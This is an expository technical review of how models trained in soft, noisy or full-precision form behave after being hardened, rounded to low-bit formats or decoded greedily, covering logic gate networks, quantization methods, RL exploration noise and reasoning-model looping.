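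This expansion is in powers of 1/T, so it is reliable only at high temperatures. The factors 1/T² and 1/T³ are 0.25 and 0.125 at T = 2, but 16 and 64 at T = 0.25, where the remainder can outweigh the curvature term. The lemma therefore doesn't justify using low temperatures, where the smoothing should be strongest, and the support for using them is experimental. Yousefi and colleagues found that the estimated trace was lower at lower temperatures. Training came within 1% of its best accuracy after 440,000 iterations at T = 0.25, compared with 918,000 at T = 1 and 1,342,000 at T = 2. Final accuracy was 56.8% at T = 0.25, 57.5% at T = 1 and 48.0% at T = 2.

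Either the noise or the hard forward pass could have closed the gap. When Yousefi and colleagues kept the noise but went back to mixtures in the forward pass, training was slightly faster but the gap was larger. Kim separated the two fully by training networks with and without noise, and with and without a hard forward pass. The networks had six layers of 64,000 neurons and classified handwritten digits with black-and-white pixels. At T = 2, the selection gaps in percentage points were:

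| Forward pass | Noise | Largest gap during training | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of gates | None | 24 | 0.6 |
| Mixture of gates | Gumbel | 40 | 2.1 |
| One gate | None | 0 | 0 |
| One gate | Gumbel | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Noise made the gap larger when training used mixtures. Kim attributes this to hedging, in which a mixture can lower the loss by outputting a value between 0 and 1 that no single gate could produce. When training used mixtures and noise, only 45–66% of the neurons in each layer ended with more than 0.9 of their weight on one gate, compared with 84–93% when training used a hard forward pass and no noise.

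The zeros in the third row are true by construction, because the training and deployed forms choose gates in the same way in that version. The final gaps were small for every method, and none exceeded 0.2 points at T = 1, so the large differences would matter only to someone who stopped training early. Still, the results count against curvature as the main explanation. The lemma describes noisy mixtures, which had the largest gaps. In the experiments by Yousefi and colleagues, which used a hard forward pass, the gap stayed low at every temperature from 0.01 to 2, although the lemma's coefficient varies by a factor of 40,000 over that range. The hard forward pass is the simpler explanation for the small gap. Smoothing may still help on harder images, where Kim didn't report the gaps in the same detail.

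Combining noise with a hard forward pass can hurt accuracy at low temperatures. In Kim's tests, accuracy on the digits fell from about 98% to about 50% at T = 0.05. At temperatures this low, nearly all the gradient goes to the gate that the noise happened to select, which reinforces random early choices. Yousefi and colleagues saw no such collapse on CIFAR-10, where they reached 56.4% at the same temperature. But they needed about 600,000 iterations to get near that level, and Kim trained for at most 60,000, so slow learning may explain part of the collapse.

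Kim's remedy, CAGE, adjusts the temperature of the backward pass to the neurons' average confidence c, the mean weight of their top gates:

T = 3 − 2.5 × (c − 1/16) / (1 − 1/16)

The temperature is 2.5 at c = 0.25, so many gates receive a gradient, and it falls to about 0.8 at c = 0.9. The forward pass stays hard, so the temperature doesn't affect which gate the network uses. On a black-and-white encoding of CIFAR-10, CAGE raised the worst accuracy across five temperature settings from 18.9% to 58.0% with noise and from 50.9% to 57.6% without noise. The best accuracy without CAGE was about 58% with or without noise, so the main benefit of CAGE is that nobody has to search for the right temperature.

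### Fixing gates during training

A network can also be made hard gradually. Progressive freezing fixes some gates while the rest of the network keeps learning and can adapt to them. It is difficult to decide which gates are ready to freeze.

In principle, one could fix the gates one at a time and always choose the option with the lowest average loss over all random completions of the network. Gerlach showed that the result is at least as good as the average hard network drawn from the gate weights. In the example with N neurons, this rule sets about half of them to "always zero", the next one to "always one" and the rest to "always zero", which is a perfect solution. A real network has far too many completions to average over, so Gerlach used an estimate:

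predicted change in loss = average of (∂loss/∂a) × (a_gate − a)

Here a is the neuron's soft output and a_gate is its output with one gate fixed. If raising the output by 1 would raise the loss by 0.5, and fixing the gate lowers the output by 0.02, the predicted change in loss is −0.01. Training already computes the derivative, so the estimate takes little extra compute.

Gerlach tested the estimate on CIFAR-10 by fixing one gate at a time to its argmax, leaving the rest of the network soft, and measuring the actual change in loss. The estimate ranked the changes well, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99 depending on the layer and network. Entropy ranked them poorly, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.45. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the correlation was 0.99 for the estimate and 0.05 for entropy.

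Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's weight is spread across gates, but not how much fixing its gate will affect the network. Suppose a neuron gives equal weight to AND and OR, and its two inputs are always equal. Its entropy is high, but both gates produce the same output, so fixing either one changes nothing. Another neuron may have low entropy because it puts nearly all its weight on one gate, but feed a part of the network where a small change has a large effect. Entropy also doesn't show whether fixing a gate will raise or lower the loss.

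The estimate was much less reliable for choosing a different gate. When Gerlach picked the gate with the lowest predicted loss, the correlation with the actual change was negative in most layers. The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line, which is reasonable only for small changes in output. The median squared change was 0.0000029 for the argmax gates and 0.42 for the gates with the lowest predicted loss. Gerlach therefore kept the argmax gates and used the estimate only to decide when to fix them. The table gives the accuracy of the final hard networks:

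| Method | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft training, argmax at the end | 64.63% | 67.67% | 59.29% |
| CAGE | 63.32% | 68.23% | 59.98% |
| Fix each gate when its entropy settles | 64.11% | 68.47% | 59.97% |
| Fix each gate when the predicted change is negative | 66.25% | 69.34% | 60.76% |
| Fix all gates at once during training | 66.41% | 69.26% | 60.50% |

Fixing every gate at once, partway through training, worked about as well as the careful schedule. Gerlach concludes that continuing to train in the hard form matters more than the order in which gates become fixed. CAGE uses hard choices throughout and still scored 1.3 points below soft training on Compact-S. It removes the mismatch between the two forms, but it doesn't necessarily find better gates.

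The wiring can also limit a network that has no discretization gap. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained deep networks with a hard forward pass, so the circuit they trained was the one they would deploy. With random wiring, extra layers barely improved accuracy. Gates in the early layers affected almost every output, and the gradients from those outputs were often too weak or cancelled each other. An and colleagues then gave each gate one input from a separate chain of gates and one directly from the image, and accuracy kept rising up to 150 layers. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) instead attributes the problem to how each neuron represents its 16 options, and proposes a more compact representation with a quarter of the parameters.

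### Architecture search and pruning

Differentiable architecture search (DARTS) uses the same relaxation to design conventional networks. At each position, the network computes a softmax mixture of candidate operations, such as different convolutions or a direct connection, and the finished design keeps the operation with the highest weight. Yousefi and colleagues note that architecture search usually allows the finished network to be retrained, which reduces the gap. Logic gates, however, have no weights of their own to retrain.

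Retraining can't help if the search picked the wrong operations. According to Gerlach, Wang and colleagues showed in 2021 that an operation's weight in the mixture does not necessarily reflect how much it contributes to accuracy, a problem similar to the one with confident gates. Instead of relying on the weights, they proposed perturbing the network and observing the effect on the task.

Pruning shrinks a network by removing parts of it. It can use the same kind of soft mask as circuit search, applied to channels (groups of related activations). A channel with a mask value of 0.3 contributes 30% of its signal in the soft network. If the threshold removes the channel, the remaining channels have to work without that contribution.

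Lin, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *S2HPruner*, compared soft and hard forms of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, cut to 15% of its computation, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They first trained only the soft network, which reached 79.41% accuracy, and then fine-tuned the two forms together. After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the soft network scored 79.91% and the hard one 76.42%. It took 250 epochs to reduce the difference from 3.49 points to 0.33.

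Their own method runs both the soft and the hard network at every training step and adds a loss term that pulls the hard network's outputs towards the soft network's. The soft network reached a final accuracy of 80.14%, and the hard one reached 79.77%. A version based on the straight-through estimator, which trained the weights only on the hard network's loss, reached 77.13%.

When Lin and colleagues trained the soft and hard networks to match each other's outputs, instead of training only the hard network to match the soft one, the hard network's accuracy fell to 65.55%. When they removed the term that trained the weights in their hard form, accuracy fell to 3.95%, not far above the 1% expected from guessing.

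### Reasoning with mixtures of tokens

Some language models reason in writing before they answer. At each step, the model normally samples one token and takes that token's embedding, a list of numbers, as its next input. With soft tokens, the next input is instead the average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Researchers hope this mixture can let the model follow several lines of reasoning at once.

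Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Some models reasoned in ordinary tokens. Others reasoned in mixtures with added random noise, which gave them the variation that reinforcement learning needs. Butt and colleagues then ran every model both ways. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without random sampling or noise:

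| Training | Run with ordinary tokens | Run with mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary tokens | 75.9% | 75.7% |
| Mixtures | 77.2% | 74.5% |

The model trained on mixtures did better with ordinary tokens, so hardening improved it. The differences were modest, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.5 points over three runs, but ordinary tokens generally did better across the models and tests.

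Training on mixtures also preserved more variety. When each model sampled 32 ordinary-token solutions per problem, the one trained on mixtures found at least one correct answer 97.9% of the time, against 94.1% for the one trained on ordinary tokens. The largest difference came when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH-500, where it scored 44.7% after training on mixtures and 20.2% after training on ordinary tokens.

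These results don't fit the pattern of the logic gate networks, probably because a logic gate network learns everything in its soft form, while the language models had already learned from ordinary text. Even before further training, the Llama model did better with ordinary tokens. Butt and colleagues also cite an analysis by Wu and colleagues, who found that language models given mixtures rely mainly on the most probable token, which would mean that hardening removes little that the model was using.

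*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) takes the same approach, using mixtures to widen exploration during training and ordinary tokens afterwards. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses soft tokens in both stages, so its models never switch from soft to ordinary tokens. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 6,517 tokens per solution on mathematics problems, compared with 5,298 for one trained and run on ordinary tokens.

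## Why does rounding a trained model's weights sometimes break it?

Most language models learn with 16-bit weights, and rounding those weights to 4 bits cuts the memory they need to little more than a quarter. The rounded model often works almost as well as the original, but sometimes it stops working altogether. Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026), in *QUASAR*, compared several ways of rounding Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. The original averages 68.4% on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and long texts. The rounded versions had these averages:

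| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 62.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% |
| AWQ | 64.8% | 48.1% | 1.0% |
| GPTQ | 65.7% | 54.1% | 1.8% |
| Standard QAT | 65.2% | 55.0% | 20.5% |

Round-to-nearest, AWQ and GPTQ are applied after training. The QAT version was trained further, with rounding in the forward pass, to reproduce the original model's token probabilities. At 4 bits, every method kept most of the original model's score. At 3 bits, some methods left the model usable and others did not. At 2 bits, only the QAT version scored well above zero.

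### How post-training methods choose the roundings

Round-to-nearest is the simplest method. It splits each weight matrix into groups, commonly of 32 or 128 weights, and spaces the levels evenly between the smallest and largest weight in the group:

s = (largest − smallest) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Here b is the number of bits and s is the distance between levels. If the weights in a group run from −0.3 to 0.6, 2 bits give the levels −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. If the largest weight is 2.7 instead, the levels are −0.3, 0.7, 1.7 and 2.7, so one unusually large weight makes rounding coarser for all the others. With 4 bits, the levels in this second case would be 0.2 apart instead of 1.

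Round-to-nearest treats two errors of the same size alike, even if one does far more harm. Other methods estimate the harm from the curvature of the loss:

L(r) − L(w) ≈ ½ (r − w)ᵀ H (r − w)

L is the loss, w is the trained weights, r is the rounded weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at w. H includes the curvature along each weight and how the errors in two weights combine. The formula leaves out the gradient term because the gradient is close to zero in a well-trained model.

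For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods simplify the problem. GPTQ works on one layer at a time to keep that layer's outputs close to the original ones. After rounding some weights, it adjusts the ones it hasn't rounded yet to make up for the error. Suppose a layer has two weights of 0.4, their inputs are always equal, and the allowed levels are 0 and 1. Round-to-nearest sets both weights to 0, so their sum falls from 0.8 to 0. GPTQ sets the first to 0, raises the second to 0.8 to compensate, and then rounds it to 1, so the sum is off by 0.2 instead of 0.8.

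AWQ protects the weights that multiply large activations, because small rounding errors in these weights have a large effect on the output. It multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activations by the same factor, so without rounding the output would be unchanged. Suppose a weight of 0.14 multiplies an activation of 10, and weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1. The weight rounds to 0.1, so the output is 1.0 instead of 1.4. With a factor of 4, the weight becomes 0.56 and rounds to 0.6, the activation becomes 2.5, and the output is 1.5. The error falls from 0.4 to 0.1, provided the larger weight doesn't widen the spacing between the rounding levels its group shares.

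To estimate which activations are typical, both methods run a small sample of data, the calibration set, through the original model. When Li and colleagues applied GPTQ to a small language model, they used 128 passages of 512 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens. The methods use the calibration data only to determine which errors matter most for reconstructing the original's outputs. The objective has no term for correct answers, refusals or any other behaviour, and inputs unlike the calibration set have little influence on the roundings.

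A rounded model can be close to the original on a reconstruction measure and still behave differently. Counathe and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and rounded models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. For Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits, GPTQ had a lower divergence than QAT (0.029 against 0.033), but the GPTQ version averaged 39.4% on ten difficult tests, while the QAT version averaged 52.6% and the original 60.9%. The versions rounded after training often failed to finish long answers. On Qwen3-8B, however, GPTQ scored slightly higher than QAT, at 37.5% against 36.6%.

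### Storage formats

A format defines which levels are available and how the file stores them. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. One of its simplest options, Q4_0, stores one scale for each block of 32 weights.

The k-quant formats group blocks of weights into super-blocks. In Q4_K, a super-block contains eight blocks of 32 weights, and each block has a scale and an offset. *QATFactory* (2026) explains that the format quantizes these numbers too, to save space. Each scale and each offset takes 6 bits, and each super-block has two 16-bit numbers that convert them to their actual values. The total is (256 × 4 + 8 × 12 + 2 × 16) / 256 = 4.5 bits per weight.

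Newer chips can compute directly with 4-bit floating-point numbers. In the MXFP4 and NVFP4 formats, the levels are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, multiplied by a scale. These levels are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. MXFP4 uses one scale for each block of 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. The scale must be a power of two. If the largest weight in a block is 0.4, the ideal scale is 0.4 / 6, or about 0.067. The nearest powers of two are 0.0625, which cuts the largest weight to 0.375, and 0.125, which puts the levels almost twice as far apart as necessary. NVFP4 allows more closely spaced scales and uses one for every 16 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight.

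Rounding a model to a given format can do more or less damage depending on how the rounded values are chosen. Counathe and colleagues compared versions of Gemma-4 E4B, a small Google model, in the Q4_0 format. The original model averaged 38.1% on ten tests, and rounding each weight to the nearest available value reduced that to 30.6%. A version rounded using an imatrix, which estimates the importance of each weight from calibration activations, averaged 35.2%.

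### A flat floor with steep walls

Li and colleagues attribute the sudden failures to the shape of the loss around the trained weights. In their account, training follows a low-loss path, the river, along the bottom of a steep-walled valley whose nearly flat floor is called the basin. Rounding does little harm while the weights stay on the floor. If the rounding levels are about as far apart as the floor is wide, rounding can put the weights on a wall even though other levels nearby would keep them on the floor.

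A single weight y is enough to show the problem. Suppose the loss is

(100 / 2) × (max(|y| − 0.4, 0))²

The loss is zero when y is between −0.4 and 0.4 and rises steeply outside that range. Training has left y at 0.25, and the two nearest levels are −0.3 and 0.7, as in the group with the large weight above. Rounding moves y to 0.7 because it is closer, which raises the loss from 0 to 50 × 0.3² = 4.5. Rounding to −0.3 would have kept the loss at 0.

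More full-precision training can't fix this because the gradient at 0.25 is zero. The curvature there is also zero, so the quadratic estimate of the loss increase is zero for both levels. QAT computes the gradient at the rounded value, 0.7, where it is 100 × 0.3 = 30. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step moves the latent weight from 0.25 to −0.05, which rounds to −0.3. The loss and gradient are both zero at −0.3, so the weight stops moving, unlike the weight in the earlier STE example, which oscillated between two levels that both had nonzero gradients.

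With two weights, the quadratic estimate can actively prefer the worse option. Li and colleagues constructed an example in which the valley runs diagonally across the grid. Let t be the position along the river and z the distance from it, and let the loss be ½(t + 0.3)² plus the wall term above with z in place of y. If the river runs at 30° through the point (1, 0) and each weight must be −1, 0 or 1, two of the nine options are:

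| Rounded weights | t | z | Quadratic estimate | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| (0, 1) | −0.37 | 1.37 | 0.002 | 46.7 |

The estimate includes the gentle curvature along the river but none across the flat floor, so it ranks (0, 1) best of the nine options, although that point is far up the wall.

Li and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, QAT moves the rounded weights back onto the floor within a limited number of steps. This limit roughly doubles when the learning rate is halved. One condition is that the floor extends more than twice the largest rounding error on each side of the river. QAT can also succeed when this condition fails, as in the one-weight example, where the floor extends 0.4 on each side and the rounding error can reach 0.5.

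### Tests on image and language models

QAT's advantage could come from its extra training rather than from any basin. To check this, Li and colleagues trained other copies of their image classifiers for about as long in full precision, then rounded them with a post-training method. For two ResNets on CIFAR-10 they used AdaRound, which also minimises a quadratic estimate, and for DeiT-Tiny, a 5-million-parameter transformer, on ImageNet they used GPTQ. QAT kept the post-training method's grid fixed, so it could improve only the weights.

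| Model (accuracy before extra training) | Bits | QAT | Full-precision training, then PTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (91.96%) | 2 | 87.92% | 84.51% |
| ResNet-20 | 3 | 91.19% | 91.08% |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 91.75% | 91.87% |
| ResNet-56 (93.50%) | 2 | 90.50% | 89.07% |
| ResNet-56 | 3 | 92.80% | 93.04% |
| ResNet-56 | 4 | 93.42% | 93.46% |
| DeiT-Tiny (72.14%) | 3 | 66.60% | 56.73% |

QAT had a clear advantage on the ResNets only at 2 bits, but on DeiT-Tiny it was already almost 10 points ahead at 3 bits. GPTQ without any extra training scored 56.78% on DeiT-Tiny, so training longer in full precision did not help. The full-precision control was run only once, but QAT's lead on DeiT-Tiny is much larger than the variation between runs at 3 bits, where the standard deviation was 0.39 points for GPTQ and 0.12 for QAT.

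These results show that QAT makes a correction that ordinary training doesn't, but not that steep walls are the reason. Any method that trains on the deployed loss could have the same advantage. Measuring the loss along straight lines from the trained weights gives more specific evidence. At 2 bits, the line towards the post-training solution soon left the low-loss region, while the loss stayed much lower along the line towards the QAT solution. Li and colleagues saw a flat floor and steep sides in five random directions, but such slices cover very little of a space with millions of dimensions.

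Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on a 213-million-parameter Llama-style language model with 4-bit floating-point weights. The loss rose steadily from the original weights to the GPTQ solution. Toward the QAT solution, it first fell below the original's loss and rose only beyond that solution. The two directions were about 92° apart. This angle is weak evidence for the account, since two unrelated directions in so many dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, but it shows that the QAT solution wasn't a small correction to GPTQ's roundings. Li and colleagues trained this model only once and describe the test as a proof of concept. Their theory also leaves out the rounding of activations.

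### What quantization-aware training still loses

Quantization-aware training (QAT) usually ends with a higher loss than full-precision training on the same data, a difference that Counathe and colleagues call the loss-floor gap. To test it, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without reasoning training, on mathematics problems. Its average on five mathematics tests rose from 24.2% to 46.1% with full-precision training and to 45.1% with 4-bit QAT. It fell to 18.7% with standard 2-bit QAT and to 0.6% with full-precision training followed by 2-bit GPTQ.

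Counathe and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch in quantization-aware training, which computes the gradient at the rounded weights but applies it to the latent (unrounded) ones. They prove an upper bound on the final loss that shrinks as the rounded weights get closer to the latent weights. The proof assumes that any point with zero gradient has the lowest possible loss, which isn't true of neural networks in general.

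Their method, QUASAR, chooses a better grid at every training step. To balance clipping error against rounding error, it tries 15 ranges for each group, from 30% to 100% of the distance between the smallest and largest weights. For each range, QUASAR then fits the scale and offset to minimise

Σᵢ hᵢ (rᵢ − wᵢ)²

where hᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient for weight i, so errors in influential weights count more. The search adds 1.4% to the time of a training step. At 2 bits, it raised the average of Qwen3-4B-Thinking to 34.8%, compared with 21.5% for the best other QAT method. That is still only about half of the original's 68.4%. At 3 bits it reached 59.5%.

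The two accounts seem to disagree about the mismatch between the two gradients, but both can be right. Counathe and colleagues treat the mismatch as an error, whereas in the one-weight example it is 30 against 0 and moves the weight to a better level. The mismatch is useful when the rounded weights are on a wall, and a better grid makes them less likely to land there. QUASAR's objective is also a quadratic estimate, but it probably wouldn't miss the wall in the example because its hᵢ come from gradients at the rounded weights. The squared gradient at 0.7 is 900, whereas the curvature at 0.25 is zero.

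Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StableQAT*, changed the backward pass instead. They replaced the STE's constant slope of 1 with

slope = (1 − k cos(π(x + x_q))) / (1 + k cos(π(x + x_q)))

where x is the weight divided by the distance between levels, x_q is its rounded value, and k controls how far the slope departs from 1. Setting k to 0 gives the STE. With their default of about 0.93, the slope is 0.03 for a weight exactly on a level, 0.2 for one a quarter of the way to the next level, and 1 at the rounding threshold. Weights near a threshold therefore get the largest share of their gradient. Chen and colleagues report more stable training and better results at 2 to 4 bits. But the slope is always positive, so by the argument of Nagel and colleagues it can't stop a weight from oscillating. Q-MINO, the method that Li proposed, deals with oscillation more directly by giving less influence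 to gradients from steps at which the rounded weights were very different.

Rounding activations causes a separate problem. A few activations can be far larger than the rest, which widens the spacing of the rounding grid for their whole block. *ReQAT* (2026) applies a rotation before rounding to spread these large values across the other activations. For example, a rotation can turn the activations 8, 0, 0 and 0 into 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the opposite rotation of the weights keeps the layer's output the same. In MXFP4 training, one type of layer caused most of the problem. With the rotation, the training loss was almost the same as when that layer kept its full precision.

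### Models trained for low-precision release

Several developers now train open-weight models with the rounding that the released version will use. Anyone who tests the released files is then testing the weights that the developer trained for deployment. Training this way doesn't by itself show that the developer ran its safety tests on those files.

The models differ in how early the rounding enters training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* has 4-bit integer weights and used QAT during post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text. The company's *Kimi K3*, with 2.8 trillion parameters, also used QAT and has MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. NVIDIA (2026) made the NVFP4 version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with quantization-aware distillation, in which the rounded model is trained to match the original's outputs.

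*InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks called experts. Its developers simulated rounding to MXFP4, a 4-bit format, from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) onwards. During reinforcement learning, the model also generated its answers with the rounded weights. The developers rounded only the experts' weights, following OpenAI's gpt-oss. The experts contain most of the parameters, so rounding them saves most of the memory.

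Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* describes how Inkling 2 Small computed its expert layers in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, in every forward pass from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. The finished model therefore needed no calibration. Backward passes used 8-bit numbers because small biases in the gradients can build up over many steps. In the largest runs, this combination was 8% faster in pretraining and 20% faster in reinforcement learning than using 8-bit numbers throughout. The model has 594 billion parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). A smaller model, Inkling 2 Mini, has a mixture of NVFP4 and 8-bit expert weights, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026).

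Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* (2026) introduced versions trained for Q4_0 and for a mobile format that stores some parts in 2 bits, as well as unquantized QAT weights for users to convert themselves. Google reports better quality than standard post-training quantization, but the advantage depends on which post-training method is used for comparison. In tests by Counathe and colleagues, Google's Q4_0 version of Gemma-4 E4B averaged 35.6%, five points above round-to-nearest but only 0.4 points above the imatrix version.

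Users can also choose versions that the developer didn't make. Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* recommended community versions made with post-training quantization as alternatives to Google's own. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* offers third-party GGUF versions of that Qwen model at 1 to 8 bits, whose weights need about 10 to 40 gigabytes of memory, so a user might download the 3-bit version to fit a laptop.

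## Does a model trained by sampling behave the same when it always takes its likeliest option?

Rounding often shifts a model's logits only slightly, but greedy decoding can turn a slight shift into completely different behaviour. Suppose a model can either refuse a request or answer it, and rounding moves the logit for refusing from 0.1 above the logit for answering to 0.1 below it. If the model samples at T = 1, it now refuses 47.5% of the time instead of 52.5%. If it decodes greedily, it goes from always refusing the request to never refusing it.

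At temperature T, a shift of δ in the log-odds changes the sampled share by at most δ / (4T). For the shift of 0.2 above, the limit is 5 percentage points at T = 1 and 50 points at T = 0.1, where the share falls from 73% to 27%. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, but a small shift changes its choice only near a tie. If the log-odds fall from 2 to 1.8, the sampled share at T = 1 drops from 88.1% to 85.8% but the greedy choice stays the same, so a greedy test shows no change until the two options swap places.

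Near-ties matter more in long answers because there are more of them. If one token in a thousand is a near-tie, a 5,000-token solution contains about five, and a different choice at any of them changes the text that all later tokens depend on. Near-ties are also why greedy decoding isn't exactly repeatable on real hardware, where tiny arithmetic differences can change which token ranks first.

Greedy decoding can also disagree with most samples from the same model. Suppose an answer starts with one of three tokens, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first always leads to "no" and the other two always lead to "yes". Sampling gives "yes" 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always gives "no".

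### Switching off exploration noise

In reinforcement learning, the noise that helps a controller explore usually disappears at deployment. Montenegro and colleagues calculated how much this can change performance when actions are continuous numbers, such as the forces at a robot's joints. They considered two kinds of noise. Action noise adds a new random number to the action at every step, while parameter noise changes the controller's weights once per episode and leaves them fixed until the next one. For action noise, they proved that

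|J_noisy − J_deployed| ≤ L × √d × σ

Here J is the average total reward, σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of components in an action, and L is the fastest rate at which the total reward can change with the actions. The same formula holds for parameter noise, with its own L and with d as the number of parameters. It follows that when the noise is turned off, the controller that performs best with noise is at most 2L√dσ worse than the best noise-free controller. Montenegro and colleagues also constructed a task in which this gap is at least 0.28L√dσ, so the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

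A simple example shows where this loss comes from. Suppose the reward equals the action up to 1 and falls by 9 for every unit beyond that. Without noise, the best action is 1. If the noise adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability, the best average action is 0.9, because with any higher average the noise sometimes pushes the action past 1. Switching the noise off leaves the controller at 0.9, with a safety margin it no longer needs, so it gets a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. If the training noise had been 0.05, the controller would have settled at 0.95.

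Less noise (smaller σ) slows learning because it makes the gradient harder to estimate. The bound on the estimate's variance grows in proportion to 1/σ². Montenegro and colleagues proved that training can still reach the best deterministic controller, provided that any point where the gradient vanishes is almost as good as the best one. With a fixed σ, halving the target error takes about 8 times as many samples, and an extra error proportional to σ remains. Choosing a smaller σ for a smaller target error removes the extra error, but halving the target then takes about 32 times as many samples in smooth problems and 128 times as many in others. They present this as a proof of convergence, not a recipe for choosing σ. The proof keeps σ fixed during each training run, whereas many practical systems learn it.

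In experiments, they trained simple linear controllers for three simulated robots with noise variances of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The difference between noisy and noise-free performance grew with the noise, as the bound suggests. But the best noise-free controllers came from fairly noisy training:

| Robot | Best variance, action noise | Best variance, parameter noise |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 10 |
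| Hopper | 10 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 1 |

Training with the least noise produced the smallest gap between the two forms but not the best controller to deploy, so a small gap is a poor target on its own.

### When the best policy is random

Limits on cost add another difficulty. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* extends the analysis to tasks with such limits. Its algorithm puts a price λᵢ on each cost and maximises

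reward − Σᵢ λᵢ × (costᵢ − limitᵢ)

Each multiplier λᵢ rises while its average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Switching the noise off changes the weighted total by at most (1 + Σᵢ λᵢ) × L√dσ, so the possible change is larger when the multipliers are large. Each individual cost changes by at most L√dσ, so a controller whose average cost in training is at least that far below the limit will still comply without noise.

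This margin works only if the cost changes gradually with the action. It doesn't cover the controller from the first section, whose cost jumped from 0 to 1 when its action exceeded 1.

The paper reports that its algorithm works well in experiments, particularly when the final controller runs without noise. It also cites an algorithm by Rozada and colleagues that learns a deterministic policy from the start, but relies on randomness in the environment for exploration. Under that algorithm's guarantee, halving the error can take about 260,000 times as many samples, compared with 64 to 256 times for noisy training followed by deterministic deployment. These are worst-case figures, and the guarantee for noisy training also allows a constant error that more samples don't remove.

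The theory needs a saddle point, which is a policy and a set of constraint weights (Lagrange multipliers) such that neither can be improved while the other is held fixed. The paper assumes that a saddle point exists for the noisy problem and, separately, for the deterministic problem, because the first doesn't imply the second. An example with two actions shows how the second assumption can fail.

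Suppose a risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the average cost may not exceed 0.6. A policy that takes the risky action with probability q has an average reward of q and an average cost of q, so the best policy within the limit takes it 60% of the time. The greedy version of that policy always takes the most likely action, which is the risky one, so its average cost rises to 1 and breaks the limit. If the limit were 0.4, the best policy would take the risky action 40% of the time, and its greedy version would always take the safe one, staying within the limit but earning no reward.

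With a limit of 0.6 and a penalty weight of λ, the policy's score is q − λ(q − 0.6). At λ = 1 the score is 0.6 for every q, so the two actions are equally good and a random mixture is stable. A deterministic policy has to either always take the risk (q = 1) or always play safe (q = 0). At q = 1 it exceeds the limit, and λ rises until playing safe scores higher. At q = 0 it is under the limit, and λ falls until taking the risk scores higher. Because λ never settles, there is no deterministic saddle point.

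More training can't fix this, since the only deterministic policy without memory that stays within the limit gets an average reward of 0. A policy that counts its steps could take the risk on exactly three of every five, which gives an average reward and cost of 0.6 without randomness.

### Why reasoning models get stuck in loops

Under greedy decoding, reasoning models sometimes repeat the same passage until they run out of tokens. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) appeared at least 20 times.

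Every model looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family. The table shows the share of looping responses at temperature 0:

| Family | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 and its teacher, QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% (teacher) |

The measured rate of looping depends on how looping is defined. When Pipis and colleagues used a looser rule, which flagged any response where a 10-gram appeared ten times, the teacher's rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were harmless, such as working that reused a long formula. The smaller models looped more under both rules.

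Harder problems usually caused more looping. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. Two Phi-4 models were exceptions. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it, which happened more on easy problems.

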